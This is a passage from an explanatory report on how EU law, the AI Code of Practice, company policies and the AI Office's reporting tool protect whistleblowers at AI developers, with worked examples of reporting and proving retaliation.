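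Some states have narrowed this choice. Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026) reports that some countries deny protection to people who have not first told the institution where the wrongdoing occurred. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) lists a German ruling that limits protection for external reports among its causes for concern. An engineer should therefore check national law before relying on Article 10.

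### Going public

Public disclosure is the most restricted route. Under Article 15 it has protection in three situations:

- The whistleblower has already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- The whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
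- The whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

An engineer therefore cannot go to a newspaper just because her company ignored her report. She must first go to the authority and give it three or even six months, unless there is a danger of the kind Article 15 describes or she has good reason to distrust the authority. Under the recitals, an authority can act appropriately by deciding that a breach is clearly minor and closing the file, so she is not always free to go to the press when it declines to go further.

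The exception for danger comes closest in the Directive to what the right-to-warn signatories wanted. It would probably cover an engineer who learns that a model due for release tomorrow will help attackers shut down hospitals, if the release would also breach EU law. An engineer who fears that models might escape human control in a few years would find it much harder to call the danger "imminent", but could argue that the damage would be irreversible.

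The recitals treat information given to elected officials or civil society organisations like information given to the press. An employee who takes confidential test results to an independent safety institute therefore probably has to meet the conditions in Article 15. The right-to-warn letter proposed such an organisation as an ordinary recipient of concerns.

A recent Hungarian case shows the risks of going public. In July 2025 Bence Szabó, a senior police investigator, began to suspect that an intelligence agency was using an investigation into child abuse material as cover to get into the main opposition party's IT system. His superiors dismissed or ignored his warnings. He spoke out in a video interview released in March 2026, lost his job before he could resign, and came under criminal investigation.

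Just Access' *The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026) argues that the Directive did not help Szabó because the conduct he described did not breach EU law. It adds that Hungarian law would not have protected the interview either, since it covers internal and external reports but not disclosures through the media. This omission is contrary to Article 15 and would also affect an engineer in Hungary who told a newspaper about a breach of the AI Act.

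### What an employer may not do

Article 19 prohibits every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its long list of examples begins with dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. It also includes less obvious acts:

- a bad performance review or reference
- ostracism or harassment
- failure to renew a temporary contract
- damage to someone's reputation on social media
- blacklisting across an industry
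- referral to a psychiatrist or doctor

Blacklisting could be a particular worry in AI because specialists in testing the most capable models have few possible employers. The Directive's list of prohibited forms of retaliation does not mention equity, but it includes financial loss and is not exhaustive. A company that cancelled a whistleblower's vested shares because of their report would almost certainly be retaliating.

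OpenAI asked departing employees in general to sign its old exit terms, whether or not they had reported anything, so it would be hard to show under the Directive that a report had prompted the threat in those terms. Article 24 fits the case better, because it requires states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit a whistleblower's rights. It expressly includes agreements to arbitrate future disputes.

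Article 24 stops a company from using a non-disclosure agreement or non-disparagement clause against a report or disclosure that the Directive protects, but it does not make these terms void in general. If a former engineer tells an authority that a developer has breached the AI Act, the developer cannot hold the contract against her. The Directive does not protect mere criticism of the developer, so a non-disparagement clause may still prohibit such criticism under national law.

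### Confidential documents and trade secrets

Under Article 21, whistleblowers do not breach any restriction on disclosure, and incur no liability of any kind for what they disclose, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They can use this defence to ask a court to dismiss claims for defamation, breach of copyright, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets.

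The word "necessary" limits how much an employee should hand over. To show that a server is badly protected, the engineer might need an access log and a description of the settings, but she would not need the weights or the training code for an unrelated model. If she sent those too, ordinary trade secret law would apply to them.

A whistleblower is not liable for acquiring or accessing documents unless doing so was a criminal offence in itself. This protects her if she reads a log that her job allows her to open, but not if she breaks into a director's email account. NEIWA (2026), a network of national whistleblowing authorities, reports uncertainty about cases in between, such as an employee who secretly records a meeting because there is no other way to obtain evidence.

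Government Accountability Project found that in five member states, and in Belgium's public sector, protection begins only when a person makes a report. An employer there might therefore punish an engineer for collecting evidence or asking colleagues questions before she reports.

### Proving retaliation: an example

Companies rarely admit that they dismissed someone for reporting. Article 21(5) deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. Suppose that the engineer who reported the server on 1 March loses her job on 20 April. A case under the Directive would go as follows:

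1. The engineer proves that she made a protected report. She has the company's acknowledgement of 8 March, and the settings she saw gave her reasonable grounds for concern.
2. She proves that she suffered a detriment by producing the dismissal letter.
3. The court presumes that the company dismissed her because of the report. She does not need an email in which a manager says so.
4. The company must now prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for the dismissal.
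5. If the company cannot prove this, the presumption stands and she can claim a remedy for retaliation.

The outcome will usually depend on step 4. If the company can show a redundancy plan from January that already included her post, it will probably win, because the decision came before the report. If it claims her work was poor, but her reviews were good until her manager began to complain on 10 March, it will probably lose.

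The case is harder if the company searches the engineer's laptop after her report and finds that she once broke company policy by sending work documents to her private email address. The breach is real, but the company would not have looked for it if she had kept quiet. Some national laws let an employer win by showing "justified reasons" of this kind. Government Accountability Project considers these laws too weak and reads the Directive as requiring the employer to prove that the dismissal was "not linked in any way" to the report. It warns that the weaker test encourages employers to investigate whistleblowers to find a pretext.

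Article 21(5) does not contain the stricter phrase, and Nowers and Terracol accept that "duly justified grounds" has proved ambiguous. A fair objection to the stricter test is that a company should be able to act if, while checking a report, it happens to discover that the whistleblower has been stealing from it. The Directive partly addresses this by preserving liability for acts unrelated to the report. A court could then distinguish serious misconduct, for which the company would have dismissed anyone, from a small lapse it would normally have ignored.

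Employees whose job is to find problems may not be protected when they report them in the course of their work. Government Accountability Project found that most member states protect this "duty speech" only if it goes through a prescribed reporting channel. A safety tester who sends her manager a dangerous result from a routine evaluation may therefore not have made a report in the legal sense, and may have no protection if the manager reacts badly. The safest course is to send the same finding through the official channel and keep the acknowledgement.

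### Remedies and penalties

Because a dismissed engineer needs an income while the case goes on, Article 21(6) requires access to interim relief, which could mean temporary reinstatement or continued pay. Member states must also ensure full compensation and free, independent advice. They may offer financial and psychological support.

The Directive lets member states decide what full compensation includes. Nowers and Terracol note that it does not expressly require an employer to reinstate a dismissed whistleblower. Money may be a poor substitute for the job if a researcher can do her work only at a company with enormous computing resources.

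Article 23 requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for anyone who hinders reporting, retaliates, brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower or reveals the whistleblower's identity, but it sets no amounts. Unlike compensation, which covers an individual's loss, a penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by retaliating. A fine that deters a small firm may not deter an AI developer with billions in revenue.

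### Late and faulty national laws

Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, found that only four member states met the December 2021 transposition deadline. The Commission opened proceedings against 24 states and took six of them to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany, Poland, Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and Estonia. According to the European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU*, every state had a transposition law by June 2024.

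The Commission published its first assessment of the national laws implementing the Directive in July 2024. It was eleven pages long and covered 24 states, according to Nowers's *Conformity Check*. It examined how states had written the Directive into national law, since there had been too little time to see how the laws worked. Roughly half of the member states had incorrectly transposed the definition of breaches affecting the EU's finances, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024). Some laws referred to the Directive without listing the fields it covers, which the Commission considered too uncertain for people who need to know whether they are protected.

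Other faults affected whistleblowers more directly. Nowers and Terracol report that states had limited who could qualify for protection, restricted direct reports to authorities, and made protection depend on motive. The European Commission also named exemptions from liability and penalties as weak points, and said it would challenge states where necessary. By April 2026 it had not brought enforcement action over the content of any national law, according to EU Whistleblowing Monitor. It had used other kinds of pressure, reportedly including withholding EU recovery funds from Slovakia and Romania.

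### The studies of April 2026

Two large studies appeared in April 2026. In one, the Government Accountability Project, working with the Whistleblowing International Network, compared the whistleblower laws of all 27 member states, as they stood on 31 December 2025, with 20 standards. A state received one point for each standard it substantially met and half a point for each it partly met. The average score was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania scored highest with 18, and Germany lowest with 10.

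The table gives the number of states in each group for seven of the standards or their parts.

| What the law should provide | Substantially | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for employees and non-employees | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Ban on gag orders and waivers | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Free choice between internal and external reporting | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| Interim relief | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| Reversed burden of proof | 9 | 4 | 14 |
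| Restoration of job or status | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Protection for reports made as part of the job | 2 | 4 | 21 |

States score well on who is protected and what employers are forbidden to do, but badly on whether a whistleblower can win a case and recover her losses. Germany's low score reflects its rules on proof and remedies, not a lack of reporting channels. An engineer in Berlin might therefore be able to report easily but struggle to win a claim after losing her job.

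The scores mainly reflect the written law, not the outcomes of cases, and every standard counts equally. A state with fewer than 20 points has not necessarily broken EU law, because the standards also draw on human rights case law and anti-corruption agreements. The Directive itself scored 16.5 out of 20 in an earlier International Bar Association study of whistleblowing laws.

*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), written for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, examines practice using case law, the work of national authorities and contributions from 19 national experts. According to Nowers's summary, employers rarely have to reinstate whistleblowers, and compensation is often slow or capped. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million across the member states, and authorities seldom impose them. Many laws repeat the Directive's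 wording on the burden of proof without shifting it to the employer in practice.

Whistleblower campaigners have an interest in finding fault, but NEIWA's members, who run the national systems, describe much the same problems. They report that many authorities cannot fine employers directly and that whistleblowers lack effective interim protection, such as immediate suspension of a dismissal.

A third project, VoiceGuard, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, including lawyers, judges and psychologists, in six countries. Many described internal channels as "compliance theatre", in which reports disappeared without an answer. By contrast, 80% of respondents in Luxembourg said that someone had handled their report professionally, but with 16 whistleblowers in the whole study, that figure represents only a few people.

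There has also been progress. Before the Directive, only about half of the member states had comprehensive whistleblower laws. Nowers and Terracol write that internal channels are now much more common, that reports have increased in some countries, and that in a few cases authorities or courts have imposed significant penalties for retaliation.

### The evaluation and the case for reopening the law

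Article 27 required the Commission to publish an evaluation of the Directive by 17 December 2025 and to consider whether it needs amending. The Commission missed that date. Its public consultation ran from January to April 2026, and Nowers expected the final report by the end of the year.

The report does not appear to have come out by early December. National experts meeting in Brussels on 27 November discussed only preliminary findings from the study behind it, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission.

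NEIWA wants the EU to amend the Directive, or issue guidance where that would be enough. It argues that people often stay silent because they cannot tell whether their concern falls within the listed fields. It proposes extending protection to reports of serious wrongdoing under national law, setting minimum standards for penalties, and requiring states to accept anonymous reports. An engineer would then have less need to check the list before speaking up, but would still have to show wrongdoing, not just danger.

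Campaigners mostly oppose reopening the directive. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* mainly blames national laws and their enforcement, which a new directive would not by itself improve. If the Commission proposed amendments, governments and members of the European Parliament could also weaken the parts that work. Nowers and Terracol consider this a real risk because the EU is trying to reduce administrative burdens on business.

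Business groups are expected to ask for the threshold for internal channels to be raised from 50 workers to 250. There is a reasonable case for this. A firm with 60 staff may receive only one report in several years, yet it must maintain a secure channel, keep records and appoint an impartial person to follow up on reports. If it had no channel, its employees could still report to an authority, and the ban on retaliation would still apply.

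But firms with 50 to 249 workers can already share the cost of receiving and investigating reports. Without an internal channel, employees would also lose the quickest way to get a fault repaired, along with a dated acknowledgement that might later help them prove retaliation. The number of staff is a poor measure of the danger an AI developer can create, since a company with 100 employees and enough rented computing power could train a very capable model. If the EU raised the threshold, it could keep the duty for smaller firms in high-risk fields, as Article 8 already allows member states to do for firms with fewer than 50 workers.

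Whether to amend the Directive or enforce it depends on the problem. The Commission can already issue guidance on the burden of proof and take states to court if their laws ignore it. Extending the Directive to new fields or setting a minimum fine would require an amendment. Employees might wait years to benefit from one, since the last states transposed the original Directive two and a half years after the deadline.

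## The EU Code of Practice: internal reporting and non-retaliation

The Directive protects people who report breaches of law. For the largest AI developers, Measure 8.3 of the Code's safety and security chapter, "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", adds a provision that also covers warnings about danger, but in much softer terms. The chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. In their statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

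### One duty and seven examples

Measure 8.3 opens with its only binding sentence. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people who manage systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. That sentence does not mention whistleblowers, reporting channels or retaliation. They come up only in the list that follows, which gives "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture:

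1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
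6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy readily available to them, for example on its website.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The last two items are joined by "and/or", so a signatory does not need all seven. The items are only examples, so a signatory could also point to something that is not on the list.

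The rest of the chapter supports this reading. Its glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Measure 8.2 uses that word to list the resources a signatory allocates to risk management, which "will include" staff, money, information and computing power. The drafters could therefore have made the list in Measure 8.3 compulsory in the same way, but did not.

The consequences for a signatory that lacks one of the seven depend on which one it lacks. A developer that runs a reporting hotline but has never surveyed its staff has not departed from the Code for that reason alone. However, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can prove adherence if the AI Office asks. The developer would need other evidence of a healthy culture, such as figures showing that people use the hotline and that managers act on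 what they learn.

Having no internal channel at all is a more serious problem for a developer, mainly under the Directive. The Code would let the developer rely on other indicators, but the Directive requires a company in the EU with 50 or more workers to have a channel. According to the chapter's recitals, Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the Directive.

If the developer dismisses an engineer because she told the AI Office about a dangerous test result, I doubt it would convince anyone by arguing that it still meets the other six indicators. Colleagues who saw her dismissed are unlikely to feel comfortable raising concerns, and the developer would soon fail the fourth and fifth indicators too. Under the recitals, every measure should also be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. But the AI Office would have to judge the company's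 culture as a whole, and a single disputed dismissal might not be decisive.

Under the sixth indicator, a signatory can keep its whistleblower policy from the public without departing from the Code. Publishing the policy on a website is only one way of making it available to workers, and a page on the company's intranet would also do.

### What the non-retaliation indicator covers

In some respects the seventh indicator is broader than the Directive, because it covers information about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken a rule. An engineer who thinks a model could help people build a biological weapon needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and does not have to identify a breach of the AI Act.

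The Code also protects "any person" who acquired the information through work for the signatory, including contractors and former staff. The protection has no geographical limit, so it covers an engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Dublin. This matters because most of the signatories discussed here are American companies.

The indicator may also help employees who report concerns about models that a developer uses only in-house, where protection under the Directive is unclear. According to the recitals, signatories should manage systemic risk over a model's entire life, including development before it reaches the market, so a warning about an unreleased model seems to fall within the indicator.

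The definition of retaliation is also broad, covering any direct or indirect detrimental action. The examples include dismissal, demotion, bad evaluations, a hostile work environment and legal action. If a signatory sued a former employee under a non-disclosure agreement because she had spoken to the AI Office, that would be retaliation. Cancelling her shares for the same reason very probably would be too.

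In other respects, the indicator is narrower than the Directive. It covers reports that a developer has misused personal data or broken copyright law only if the problem also creates a systemic risk. It does not mention threats of retaliation or colleagues who help a whistleblower.

The largest omission is internal reports. An engineer who is punished for taking a dangerous result to her manager is not covered, because she has not given information to an authority. The second, fourth and fifth indicators concern how the company should treat her, but none of them mentions retaliation.

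Much of the danger of retaliation lies in internal reporting. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission on this point. The paper is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin that supports insiders at AI developers. It reports that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two percentages describe different groups, so they do not prove that internal reporting is riskier than going to an authority. They do suggest that a rule that protects only reports to authorities will miss most retaliation.

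### Does it protect people who go to the press?

The seventh indicator protects a person "publishing or providing information" acquired through their work "to competent authorities". This awkward wording can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, "to competent authorities" modifies both verbs, and the indicator covers only people who go to an authority. On the broad reading, the phrase modifies only "providing", so the company would not be free to retaliate against someone who published information about systemic risks in a newspaper or on a blog.

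The best argument for the broad reading is that people don't normally speak of "publishing" information to an authority. If the indicator covered only disclosures to authorities, "providing" would have been enough, and lawyers normally assume that each word in a legal text has a purpose. The instruction to interpret the Code by its purpose may also support this reading, since publicity can force a company to deal with a risk.

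But the broad reading would cover public disclosures that the Directive does not protect, because Article 15 of the Directive sets conditions for protection and the indicator sets none. If an engineer sent confidential test results straight to a newspaper, without first telling anyone at the company or the AI Office, the Code would treat her dismissal as a sign of bad culture. It would be strange to make such a large change through one word in the last item of a list of examples. The recitals also preserve confidentiality obligations to the extent that EU law requires them.

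The narrow reading seems more likely to me, although it gives "publishing" almost no effect. The Commission could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

The answer makes only a limited difference to the engineer herself. If she tells a newspaper about the badly protected server and loses her job, neither reading gives her a claim against her employer, and only national whistleblower law could give her one.

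### How the wording changed

Whistleblowing was more prominent in the drafts. The first draft, from November 2024, had a separate measure on whistleblowing protections. By the third draft, from March 2025, this had become a commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office or a national authority about systemic risks. Signatories would also have committed to telling their workers every year about any AI Office mailbox for such information.

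The final text of July 2025 moved non-retaliation into the list of examples in Measure 8.3. This change weakened the text most, because a signatory that retaliated would have broken the March commitment outright. The yearly notice is now about the company's own policy, so a signatory can follow the example without mentioning the AI Office. But the final wording also extends to anyone who has worked for the signatory, and it adds the puzzling word "publishing".

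The chairs did not explain this change. Their statement refers in general terms to difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". One plausible constraint is that the AI Act already dealt with whistleblowers by extending the Directive, and a code meant to help companies comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk was a poor place for a second set of employment rights. The chairs still seem to have thought the existing rights were inadequate, since they named whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

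According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied elsewhere against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The report does not connect this lobbying with the Code. Anthropic has not opposed every such law, and publicly endorsed a Californian one in September 2025.

### Who signed, and what a signature changes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to early June 2026, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral as signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter contains Measure 8.3, so xAI has accepted the same wording on retaliation as the other signatories. Meta declined to sign. Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had taken no public position.

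Signing the Code helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but it gives employees no new rights. An engineer at OpenAI cannot sue under Measure 8.3. At most, she can tell the AI Office what happened, and the office can consider that when assessing whether OpenAI is following the Code.

Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention risk culture or retaliation, so Meta could in principle comply with it without promising whistleblowers anything. The Directive still covers Meta's workers in the EU. The lack of a promise matters most for an engineer at Meta in California who wants to warn a European authority about a danger that breaks no rule, because the Code does not cover her and the Directive probably does not either.

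### What six developers publish

Employees can see how much of this a company has adopted by reading its own policy. Of the six companies, OpenAI has made the fullest policy public. It first published one in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The AI publication *Transformer* criticised that version in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* for having few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, whose job would be to defend the company.

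In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the compliance team oversees reports, and staff can use an anonymous line that lets investigators reply without learning who made the report. Staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first.

OpenAI's new policy separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, opens a fact-finding process and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the compliance team asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation and has no deadline.

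If an engineer at OpenAI reports that a colleague has deliberately bypassed the controls on a server that holds model weights, she gets an investigation and a timetable, because this is a security violation. If another engineer reports that a new model could help attackers shut down hospitals and that the planned safeguards are too weak, he gets a review, which may end with the answer that senior people have already considered the point. There is a reasonable case for treating the two reports differently, because colleagues can honestly disagree about a forecast. But the second report is the kind that the right-to-warn signatories cared about most.

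The policy has an appendix for EU countries where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. It extends protection to everyone listed in Article 4 of the Directive and explains when disclosures to the media may be protected. One line could mislead people because it suggests that a whistleblower may qualify for this protection after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under Article 15, an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself, so an engineer who relied on the appendix might not be protected.

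In December 2025, Anthropic published an internal reporting policy that covers only suspected failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Unpublished policies cover other concerns. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through an outside provider, and reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. The company also promises to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI believes no other leading AI developer had publicly done.

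A breach of a voluntary safety policy often breaks no law, so Anthropic's policy covers reports that most whistleblower laws do not. But the policy is narrow, and an employee who suspects a breach of the AI Act unrelated to the scaling policy cannot tell from the public document how the company would treat the report.

The other four publish much less:

- **Google DeepMind** has no public policy of its own. Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and Google counts this as a public whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute does not.
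- **Meta** refers in its code of conduct to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot obtain. The company told the Institute that it was writing new procedures for reporting AI risks, including breaches of its own safety framework.
- **xAI** has said only in general terms that employees may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.
- **Mistral** states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but has published neither the policy nor a summary.

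The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) fills some of the gaps with the companies' answers to a survey in late 2025. xAI, which had signed the Code's safety chapter months earlier, answered that its policy explicitly covered violations of law. It ticked none of the other options, such as breaches of its own safety framework or pressure to suppress concerns. When asked which forms of retaliation the policy expressly prohibited, from dismissal to legal action, it chose "none of the above".

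OpenAI's answers show that such a survey can be hard to interpret. When asked whether its policy protected people who went to regulators, journalists or civil society groups after internal channels failed, OpenAI chose the most protective option but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. It also acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, though they exempt internal reports and reports to regulators.

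### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. According to AIWI (2025), only OpenAI had published its policy at the time.

The campaign rates how open companies are about their whistleblowing policies, not how good those policies are. AIWI's *AI Companies* describes three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to evaluate it. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many whistleblowers later left the company. In the first ratings, all six developers reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2. Anthropic later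 published a partial policy, and AIWI then counted four of the six as still not publishing theirs.

AIWI's main argument is that employees do not know or trust their companies' internal reporting systems. Many of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not understand their company's procedures. One former insider believed that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal reporting. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and insiders who talk to a whistleblower charity may be more suspicious than their colleagues. Still, publishing the rules would let people read them without anyone knowing.

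Good arguments against publishing whistleblowing policies are hard to find. The policies describe procedures and contain no trade secrets, and companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. Nevertheless, one AI company, which The Information does not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

The Future of Life Institute also tries to measure quality. Its 2026 index scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, many of which come from the Directive and international standards. They include whether the company acknowledges reports within seven days and whether it protects people who disclose a breach of its safety framework. A company gets 0 on any criterion with no information available. The table shows these scores alongside what each company had signed and published by June 2026.

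| Company | Safety chapter of the Code | What it publishes | Policy quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Declined | Code of conduct, harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | Signed | General statement | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Signed | Statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |

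Employees evidently can't infer much about a company's whistleblowing policy from its signing the Code. Meta, which refused to sign, scores far above two companies that signed. Mistral's position is particularly awkward because, as a European company, it has been subject to the Directive from the start. Its score may reflect a lack of disclosure more than the policy itself, since it published almost nothing and did not answer the survey.

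The order of the top three means very little. The index gives OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy expressly provides for it. A full score there would raise OpenAI's total to about 5.6. Google scores 10 on each of the four points specific to AI safety, but the index shows an average of 9 for that group. With the correct average of 10, Google would come first.

A more basic problem is that Google's score rests largely on what the company told the Institute about policies that nobody outside can read, and the Institute accepts that it cannot verify such claims. AIWI cites a Dutch comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in which Google ranked among the bottom three. The two ratings are also not fully independent, because AIWI helped the Institute research policy quality.

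None of the six companies commits to monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation, and none has an outside body certify its system. Only Meta scores any points for how it runs and checks its system, because it trains its staff. Anthropic scores no points for deadlines because its public policy doesn't set any.

AIWI has examined only OpenAI's policy in any depth. It sent the company 13 recommendations on the 2024 version, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version addresses eight of them at least in part. OpenAI replied that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. The remaining gaps include that staff cannot appeal an outcome and that it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from the executives it might have to investigate. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not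 be enforceable in court, especially in the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason.

### Policy and practice

A company with a good policy can still treat its critics badly. Meta is enforcing a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator has barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's response is that she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. Measure 8.3 would probably not help her even if Meta had signed the Code, because a memoir about a social media company is unlikely to count as a report on systemic risks from an AI model.

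OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 is closer to the Code's subject. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating a security incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. These details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article co-written by Karl Koch, who founded AIWI and has long campaigned on the issue. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

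If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals were ordinary discipline over confidential information, which the Code does not forbid. If the researchers are right, the dismissals would count against OpenAI under the second and third indicators, which concern challenging decisions and the independence of risk staff. The seventh indicator would still not apply, because an independent evaluator is not a competent authority and sharing information with it in confidence is not publishing.

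OpenAI's own policy has the same gap. It protects reports to government bodies but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Three months before the dismissals, the Institute's index gave the company 0 out of 10 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators. That score was fair for reports to outside safety bodies but too low for reports to regulators.

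## The AI Office's whistleblower tool

On 24 November 2025 the AI Office opened the reporting channel that the chairs of the Code had asked for. It consists of an online form with a secure inbox. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), it was the first channel anywhere specifically for people who work on AI. AIWI had advised the Commission on the channel's policies, so its favourable assessment is not fully independent.

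### Who may use it, and for what

The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's questions and answers, which list current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers. The tool also takes reports about companies that merely use an AI system that the AI Office directly supervises, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

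People outside the EU may also use the tool. But when it opened, the whistleblower charity Blueprint for Free Speech pointed out in *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* that the AI Office cannot protect an engineer in San Francisco from retaliation.

When the tool launched, the European Commission invited reports of possible breaches of the AI Act and of "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer could therefore describe a danger without naming the article it breached. The Commission's current page invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations", which could mean that a harmful practice must itself be a violation. The difference may matter little in practice, because the AI Office can enforce only the AI Act. It could learn from a warning about a lawful danger, but could not order the company to do anything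 about it.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose an engineer in a developer's Paris office finds model weights on a badly protected server and decides to use the tool.

She should prepare before she opens the form. Koivula and Koch advise people to research their options on a personal device, because employers may monitor work computers. They consider it safer to photograph the screen with a personal phone, with its Wi-Fi off, than to take a screenshot. She should photograph only what shows the fault. Koivula and Koch also recommend writing a dated timeline, stating facts rather than opinions, and getting legal advice before disclosing anything.

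She can write in French or any other official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives the deadlines that follow. If she submits the report on Monday 1 March 2027, they work out roughly like this:

1. By 10 March, seven working days later, the AI Office confirms that it has received the report.
2. By 19 March, after fourteen working days, it tells her whether it is competent to handle the case. If it isn't, it can direct her to a national channel.
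3. By about the start of June it tells her what it has done or plans to do. In exceptional cases it may take until September.

In between, the office can ask her questions through the inbox, and she can answer without giving her name. It might ask who administers the server, or whether anyone has fixed it since. If she never logs in again, the investigators have only her first message to work with.

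On its current page, the Commission confirms the anonymity, the choice of languages and the inbox, but does not mention deadlines, so the time limits are best read as promises made at launch. They cover replies to the whistleblower, so the office can meet all of them while the server is still insecure.

According to AIWI, three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. The Directive imposes strict confidentiality on national authorities but not on EU bodies, so the AI Office adopted the same standards voluntarily. AIWI had not seen any other EU body do this, but acknowledged that it could not check how the protections work in practice.

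The tool can hide the engineer's name, but her employer may still recognise her from what she knows. If she complained to her manager about a server in February and the AI Office asks about it in April, the company will easily guess who reported it. The office could reduce this risk by requesting the security records of every server that holds model weights, though it would then have more records to review.

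Anonymity can also make a later court case harder. To benefit from the reversed burden of proof, the engineer must show that she made a report, so she should keep her login details and the acknowledgement. Even then, the company may argue that it could not have punished her for a report it did not know about.

### The two complaint channels

The AI Office runs two other channels, and an employee could easily pick the wrong one.

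| Channel | Who may use it | Anonymous? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider or deployer | Yes | General-purpose models, and AI systems the AI Office supervises |
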